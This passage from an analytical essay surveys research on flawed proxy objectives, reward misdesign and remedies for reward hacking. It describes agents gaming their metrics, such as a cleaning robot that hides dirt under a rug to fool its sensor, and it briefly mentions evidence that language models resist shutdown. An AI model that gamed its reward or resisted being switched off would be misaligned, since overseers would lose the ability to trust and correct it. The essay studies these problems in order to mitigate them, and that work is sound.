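A shopping trip shows why the bound takes this form. A woman sends her brother to a town with 1,000 shops to buy her a present, with a note that ranks the possible items. Only one shop will be open, and neither of them knows which. She would like one item in 1,000, and he knows nothing about her taste, so he will buy the available item that ranks highest in her note. In the simplest case, where each outcome is worth either 1 or 0, the bound holds without the term σ̄/2. If she wants an even chance of a good present, she needs D(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or about 4 bits, for each shop. Her note has to cover all 1,000 shops, so it needs about 4,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues describe such a note as a contingency plan, which must include safe outcomes for all the circumstances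 the agent might face.

### How far the conditions hold

If p were one in a billion and the rest of the example stayed the same, the bound would be 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand but small compared with the data AI companies already use. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for a coding agent by treating an outcome as a record of every input the software will receive. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan would need millions or billions of such outcomes. For D to reach one terabyte with V† at 0.5, y would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

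Safe outcomes could be that rare among all conceivable records, because nearly all conceivable records are meaningless noise. But a capable agent can learn from the world that such noise never occurs, so the designer doesn't need to rule it out. The model excludes this help because, under the second condition, learning what is attainable reveals nothing about what people want. But real people mostly want things their world can provide, such as food and company.

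The third condition is also doubtful, and Marklund and colleagues call it a limitation. In the shopping example, it means that the woman's opinion of one scarf reveals nothing about her opinion of another. But she could rule out thousands of items by saying "nothing made of wool". Their second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are still independent across cells. The bound then depends on the chance of attaining any outcome in a cell. They argue that this may be no higher than the chance of attaining a single outcome, if similar outcomes are attainable together or not at all.

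If a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable one time in 1,000 and independently of the others, the agent can attain at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, so the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Most real cases probably lie between these two values, since a shop that stocks one blue scarf is more likely to stock another.

The fourth condition means that the designer's knowledge of the environment can't affect the proxy. But the woman could phone the town and find out that only ten shops might be open, which would cut her note to about 40 bits. AI developers do something similar when they collect people's comparisons of a system's actual outputs, or change a reward after seeing how a model behaves. We can partly satisfy the condition by taking everything the designer knows as given and applying the theorem only to what the agent will discover later. This makes p larger,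 perhaps much larger. The bound could still be large for an agent that finds strategies nobody has thought of, as long as the designer finalizes the proxy before the agent finds them.

The theorem also concerns an agent that has complete knowledge of how its actions affect outcomes and fully maximises its proxy. Marklund and colleagues note that companies often train a system for a limited time, then stop updating it, and that it isn't explicitly maximising an outcome-based objective when people use it. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial development therefore seems too strong. They have shown that a fixed proxy is very hard to make safe when people's wishes follow few patterns that the agent can use and when its designers can't foresee what it will be able to do.

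### Rewards that experts wrote by hand

Abel and colleagues repeat a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Researchers who write reward functions have to choose numbers like these all the time. "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" (2021), by Brad Knox and colleagues, examines how well they do it by applying eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars.

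One check on a reward function is to compare its scores for a car that crashes halfway through its journey and a car that stays parked. Another is to work out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. If arriving safely earns 100, crashing earns −100 and staying parked earns 0, that rate is 50%. If the car also earns points for distance, a crash halfway might earn 10 in total, and driving would then score higher than staying parked even when a crash is certain.

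Knox and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they could test this way scored the crash higher than staying parked. Even under the most cautious one, a driver could crash about 2,000 times as often as they estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States and still score at least as well as a parked car. The reward functions were for research, mostly in simulators, and nobody was proposing to put the cars on the road. Their designers may also have had a practical reason for small penalties, because a program penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. But a reward chosen for that reason is a poor statement of what people want from a driver.

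In "The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design" (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues had thirty experts in reinforcement learning write reward functions for an agent on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its task was to spend as much time as possible not hungry. The experts only had to choose a number for each combination of hunger and thirst, but more than half wrote a reward function that got the task wrong.

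The reward designers typically judged how good each situation was by itself and forgot that the agent would add up the rewards. In an invented example, an agent earns 1 for each step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water might spend four steps satisfied, three only hungry and three thirsty, for a total of 6.4. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns nearly 8, even though the ranking of situations seems sensible.

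Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using, so the same reward could work badly with another algorithm. In a survey, 92 per cent of practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

Later researchers have automated some of this work. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues (2023) built Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote and revised reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. But Eureka chose between candidates using a separate measure of success that people had supplied. If that measure covers only whether a robot opens a drawer, Eureka can't detect that people also cared about the cup on top. In 2025, Calarina Muslimani and colleagues tested a score for how closely a reward function ranks behaviour the way a person does.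 It helped 11 practitioners choose better reward functions, though it can detect only mistakes that affect the behaviour they have ranked.

### Incomplete contracts

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares this difficulty to the one employers have when they write contracts. Economists generally assume that contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, describing it all would cost too much, and a court couldn't verify some of it. An incomplete contract may therefore be a sensible choice, even for people who could have written a longer one.

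Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk round the vase, because she knows that her employer would object to the damage and that a court would probably read a duty of care into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should try to give machines a similar ability to fill gaps from shared norms, instead of relying on a complete reward function.

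Current language models have learned these norms well, which makes the proposal more practical than it was in 2019, but learning a norm does not ensure that a machine will follow it.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth presents the difficulty as a choice between two kinds of utility function. A broad one depends on enough features of the world to plausibly capture what people value, but people typically can't write it down and use it. A narrow one, such as money, is easy to write down but will eventually fail as a proxy if his balance conditions hold.

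Decision theorists might reply that nobody has to write down a utility function, because a person whose preferences satisfy the standard axioms already acts as if she were maximising one. Neth answers that the axioms provide very little guidance because they require only consistency. An AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. Bowling and colleagues' result doesn't provide that guidance either, since it shows that a reward exists for any preferences that meet the axioms, including terrible ones.

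Another reply is that the system should learn people's preferences. Neth doubts that this is any easier than constructing a proxy, because under the usual assumptions, learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning her utility function. He may be slightly too pessimistic, since the reward models in RLHF respond to far more than anybody could list and are therefore broader than a metric like money. But Gao and colleagues' experiments show that such models can also fail when a policy optimises them hard enough.

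## Planning with a metric known to be imperfect

If even a broad, learned reward model can fail under hard optimisation, a designer will usually be working with a metric she knows is wrong somewhere. She can replace it as circumstances change, protect the features it leaves out, optimise it less hard, or treat it as uncertain. Each remedy requires some knowledge that the metric doesn't supply, so the remedy helps only if she has that knowledge.

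### Changing the metric as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out which features a metric should contain at each moment in their model. They rank features by sensitivity, or value gained per unit of cost:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender example, U is the sum of four features and the budget limits the sum of their squares, so a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). The service started with revenue and engagement quality each at 4, and diversity and well-being each at 5. A small amount of budget therefore raised U by 0.125 per unit if used on revenue and by 0.1 per unit if used on diversity.

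As mentioned earlier, a metric made of the J most sensitive features is reliable near the starting state if the planner never sacrifices more than it needs to (their Theorem 3). The theorem also requires that no features tie for the last of the J places, and that the metric scores its features as U would if every other feature stayed at its starting level. The planner then reduces diversity only to increase something in the metric, and near the start that gain is worth more than what it gives up.

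The designer can repeat this by checking the sensitivities at regular intervals and choosing a new metric each time. U keeps rising as long as the planner can't leave the safe neighbourhood between checks, so a faster planner needs more frequent checks. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive features are tied. In the recommender, this happens when all four features are at 5, which is the best possible state.

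Other starting points are less convenient. Suppose revenue, quality and diversity all start at 3 and well-being at 8.54, which uses the whole budget. U is 17.5, well below the maximum of 20, but three features tie for the highest sensitivity. If the metric includes only two of them, say revenue and quality, the planner could raise revenue by reducing diversity, which counts just as much toward U.

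Proposition 5 avoids this by putting the most and least sensitive features in the metric and requiring the planner to hold all the others fixed. Here each round runs until the two features balance:

| Round | Features in the metric | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.54 | 17.5 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
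| 2 | Quality, revenue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.40 | 19.4 |
| 3 | Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if U has diminishing or constant returns, marginal costs don't fall as features rise, and the compactness condition holds.

Neth objects that the procedure requires the designer to measure what she couldn't measure before. The first round needs a value for community well-being, which was the hardest feature to measure and one reason for using a proxy. To find the sensitivities, she also has to know how U responds to every feature. And she can hardly hold a feature fixed if she can't tell whether it is changing. His earlier objection to the compactness condition applies here too.

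These objections are strong against Proposition 5 but somewhat weaker against Theorem 3. If the metric has only one feature, the designer needs to know only which feature is most worth increasing for its cost, not the value of U or even the size of any sensitivity. People can often make that kind of judgment without measuring anything precisely.

Neth accepts that changing a metric can sometimes prevent it from failing. He defends people who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence, because the test was only a proxy and passing it may have revealed a flaw in it. OpenAI did something similar when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified.

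### Protecting what the metric leaves out

A designer could forbid the planner to change any feature the metric omits, instead of adding those features to the metric. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this removes the problem completely if the metric scores the included features as U would with the omitted ones at their starting levels. The metric then equals U in every state the planner can reach. The recommender that started at (4, 4, 5, 5) would raise revenue and quality to 5 each and stop at the best state.

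But the rule also prevents trades that people would welcome. If the service started with revenue and quality at 2, diversity at 9 and well-being at 3, it could raise U only from 16 to about 16.5, because it couldn't give up any of its excess diversity.

In practice nobody can list every feature that a planner should leave unchanged, so researchers have tried penalising change in general. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein (2017) proposed comparing the likely state of the world with what it would have been if the AI system had never existed, and penalising a large difference. This penalty would give a box-carrying robot some reason to avoid a vase that its designers forgot to mention.

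A penalty for changing the room can create bad incentives, depending on what the room is compared with. If a robot loses points whenever the room differs from how it was that morning, it has a reason to stop other people from moving the furniture. Comparing the room with how it would have been without the robot may lead the robot to undo its own good work. For example, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems in small grid worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by penalising actions that left the robot unable to reach states it could otherwise still have reached.

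Someone still has to decide how to measure change and how heavily to penalise it. A measure that counts moved objects may treat a broken vase the same as a chair pushed aside. If the penalty is too small, the robot breaks the vase, and if it is too large, the robot may not move at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think it will be hard to build a robot that reliably avoids affecting a large and unknown set of features.

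A designer who knows how a planner might exploit a flawed metric can forbid those actions. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests this on a simulated robot in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so removing dirt and covering it earn the same reward. A robot trained only on the sensor covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

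Osei then trained a robot with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying it when time ran out. The robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads, and the sensor's final reading was the same as before. Osei writes that this robot abandoned no dirt, but the paper's tally shows three patches gone from the sensor's view. Two had been delivered and none covered, so the robot must have been holding the third at the end.

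The penalty may not fully explain the second robot's better performance. That robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recordings of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the experiment, new data gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the robot trained only on the sensor. All training and testing also used a single room layout.

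Osei's more interesting result is that, in this room, the rise in the sensor's count always equals the dirt delivered, plus the dirt covered, plus any dirt the robot is still holding at the end. If the designer caps the last two at K in total, the amount delivered must be at least the rise in the count minus K. Osei proved that this bound holds in every run, not just on average, but did not train a robot under such a cap. The proof works because each patch of dirt can have only one of these outcomes and the designer knows every way to cheat, whereas most designers learn about a cheat only after a planner has used it.

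### Searching less

Early stopping keeps the metric but ends the search before the harm outweighs the gain. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues propose such a stopping rule in "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" (2024). The timing doesn't always need to be exact. The original recommender does the most good when its metric reaches 10, and the designer is still better off than at the start until the metric reaches 13.4. If the metric rises by one point a month, she has more than three months after the peak to notice the problem.

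Neth suggests a version that requires very little measurement. The designer builds the best metric she can and starts the planner. She doesn't need to know the value of U, only whether things are generally getting better or worse. If they get worse, she stops the planner, tries to build a better metric and starts again. This may never reach the best state, and things could get worse from the first moment, but she won't keep optimising once she sees a decline.

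The rule fails if nobody can tell whether results are getting better or worse. German foresters would have had to wait about a century to see later crops of spruce grow poorly. OpenAI, by contrast, could tell within days that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, because users could see the flattery in the model's replies.

Even a visible decline may have nothing to do with the planner. A bad harvest can make an economy worse while a sound policy is helping, and a good harvest can hide the damage from a bad policy. A comparison group solves much of this problem. The investigators in the heart trial were able to follow something close to Neth's rule because some of their patients were taking a placebo. Random audits can also help, if the auditors can recognise the harm.

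For AI systems, the rule also assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is probably easier to ensure that AI systems can be switched off than to find the right metric for every state of the world.

Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, reduce the search in another way. A quantiliser starts from an ordinary source of plans, such as those people would normally suggest. It ranks the plans by the metric and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Since no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original source, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking a plan at random from that source.

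Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. One is a disaster worth −500, 99 are worth 10 each, and the rest are worth nothing. The metric ranks the disaster first and the 99 good plans next.

| Rule | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 0.49 |
| Pick at random from the top 100 | 4.9 |
| Pick at random from the top 10 | −41 |
| Pick the highest-scoring plan | −500 |

Choosing from the top 100 gets nearly all the benefit of a good plan, with a 1% chance of disaster. Choosing from the top 10 raises that chance to 10% without making the good plans any better. If the disaster were worth −2,000, choosing from the top 100 would have an expected value of −10.1. The designer has to choose q without seeing this table, and the guarantee depends on the quality of the source of plans. A planner that makes the same kind of choice every day will also eventually choose the disastrous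 plan.

### Treating the metric as evidence

A planner might behave more cautiously if it treated the metric as evidence about the true objective. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for this called inverse reward design. The planner infers which true objectives would have made the designer's reward function a sensible choice in the situations she designed it for.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a park with paths and lawns. Her reward function subtracts 1 for each metre of path and 3 for each metre of lawn. It has no term for water, because the park has none. In another park, an ordinary planner would assign no penalty to crossing a pond. A robot using inverse reward design recognises that any penalty for water would have led to the same behaviour in the first park, so it stays uncertain what the true penalty is. If it plans cautiously, it goes round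 the pond.

It may also refuse to cross a safe bridge because the first park had no bridges. And it relies on the designer having written a reward function that works in the situations she had in mind. In a study by Serena Booth and colleagues, experts often failed to write one even for a small grid.

Engineers can get another measure of doubt by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ. Suppose three models each score a plain answer at 7 and score a strange one at 12, 11 and 1. The strange answer has the higher average, but a planner that uses the lowest score will choose the plain one. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that such ensembles help reduce overoptimisation, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that they don't eliminate reward hacking.

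*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to a reward when several estimates of an action's long-run value differ, or when annotators disagree about the reward itself. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking on small grid worlds with simulated annotators. The method assumes that large errors occur where there is a lot of disagreement. That is reasonable for unfamiliar situations, but models trained on the same people's choices can all make the same mistake. If none of the evaluators could see that an installation had failed, the models may well agree that it succeeded.

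### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues' method for correlated proxies uses familiar behaviour to decide how far to trust the metric. It needs a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the metric and the true reward have a correlation of r. The planner then maximises

average metric score − λ√D

where D measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from the reference policy's. To calculate D, take how many times as often each situation and action occurs under the new policy as under the reference policy, subtract 1, square the result, and average it over the reference policy's behaviour. The weight λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the metric under the reference policy, so a less reliable metric brings a larger penalty.

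Suppose human drivers block a slip road 1 per cent of the time. The value of √D is about 0.1 for a policy that blocks it 2 per cent of the time and about 4.9 for one that blocks it half the time. The planner can change common behaviour with little penalty, but incurs a large one if it makes a rare action routine.

Liu and colleagues extended this in 2026 by training the planner against every possible true reward that has the right correlation with the metric. In this max-min approach, a simulated opponent picks the reward under which the current policy does worst, and the planner is trained to do well under that reward. A formula gives the opponent's best choice, so the method doesn't have to search through all the possible rewards.

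First rescale the metric and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the metric plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the metric. If p is the new policy's average metric score, the worst possible remainder averages −√(D − p²). The new policy's improvement in true reward is therefore at least

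r·p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

provided that the new policy never enters a situation the reference policy never visits. With r at 0.8, a policy with p = 1 and D = 1.25 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.5. One with p = 2 and D = 13 scores twice as high on the metric but could lower the true reward by 0.2.

Liu and colleagues tested the max-min method in five small simulations. Three came from Pan and colleagues, and the fourth was a tomato-watering game. The fifth used a 70-million-parameter model to reward a language model's answers and an 8-billion-parameter model to supply the true reward. Figures in the table are comparable only within a row. The last two columns are in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy.

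| Simulation | True reward, reference policy | True reward, Laidlaw's method | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw's method | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Covid policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
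| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies beat the reference policy on the true reward in all five simulations and had better worst cases than Laidlaw's method. But Laidlaw's method earned more true reward in three of the five. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models reached only 16.12, which is some evidence that disagreement between models isn't enough by itself.

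The reference policy's worst-case figure is zero by definition, and every trained policy's is negative, so none of the trained policies was guaranteed to improve on it. The max-min training also can't have found the best policy by its own standard, because the reference policy scores higher. The figures leave out situations that the reference policy never visited, where the true reward could be anything.

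Liu and colleagues got positive figures from a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in Covid policy when the true reward could use only features in the metric, but fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward could use features the metric left out.

The designer also has to choose r, which she can't calculate without the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the max-min policy did better than the reference policy with r at 0.3 or 0.4, but worse at the other six values from 0.1 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case figure, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward. This way of choosing r worked, but the evidence comes from a single traffic simulation.

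Methods of this kind need a reference policy that is already fairly good. They work best when large improvements don't require unfamiliar behaviour, though in Laidlaw and colleagues' own Covid experiment they apparently did.

### Whether to use a proxy at all

Neth defines two quantities that help a designer decide whether better measurement is worth paying for. Let s₀ be the starting state and s\* the state in which the metric is highest. Ideal proxy loss compares s\* with the best feasible state, and actual proxy loss compares it with the start:

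ideal proxy loss = max U − U(s\*)

actual proxy loss = U(s₀) − U(s\*)

If several states tie for the highest score, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest U to get a cautious estimate. Unlike his balance conditions, both losses depend on how much better one state is than another.

The recommender and the world of happiness and beauty give quite different results:

| | Recommender | Happiness and beauty |
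|---|---|---|
| U at the start | 18 | 4 |
| Highest possible U | 20 | 6.64 |
| U after maximising the metric | 14.1 | 4.25 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Actual proxy loss | 3.9 | −0.25 |

Suppose that measuring all four of the recommender's features and then maximising U would use up 1 unit of utility. The designer would end up with 19, compared with 14.1 from the metric, so she should do so. But if measuring beauty as well as happiness uses up 3 units, people would end up with 3.64, less than the 4.25 they get by maximising happiness alone. They should keep the proxy, even though it leaves no beauty at all.

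In Neth's comparison, better measurement beats maximising the metric whenever it costs less than the ideal proxy loss. But a designer can often leave things as they are. If measuring the recommender's features cost 3, she would end up with 17, which is better than the 14.1 from running the planner to the end but worse than the 18 she already had, so she should neither measure the features nor run the planner to the end. When the actual proxy loss is positive, measurement is worthwhile only if it costs less than the difference between the ideal and actual losses, which is 2 here.

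Both losses assume that the planner maximises the metric completely. A designer who could reliably stop the recommender at its peak would reach 20 without measuring anything else. Better measurement is therefore most valuable when the planner is powerful and hard to stop.

Nobody can calculate these losses exactly without knowing U, but a trial can sometimes estimate them. The extra deaths in the heart trial were the actual proxy loss from treating the heart recordings instead of measuring survival. Without the trial, doctors would have incurred the same loss with every new patient.
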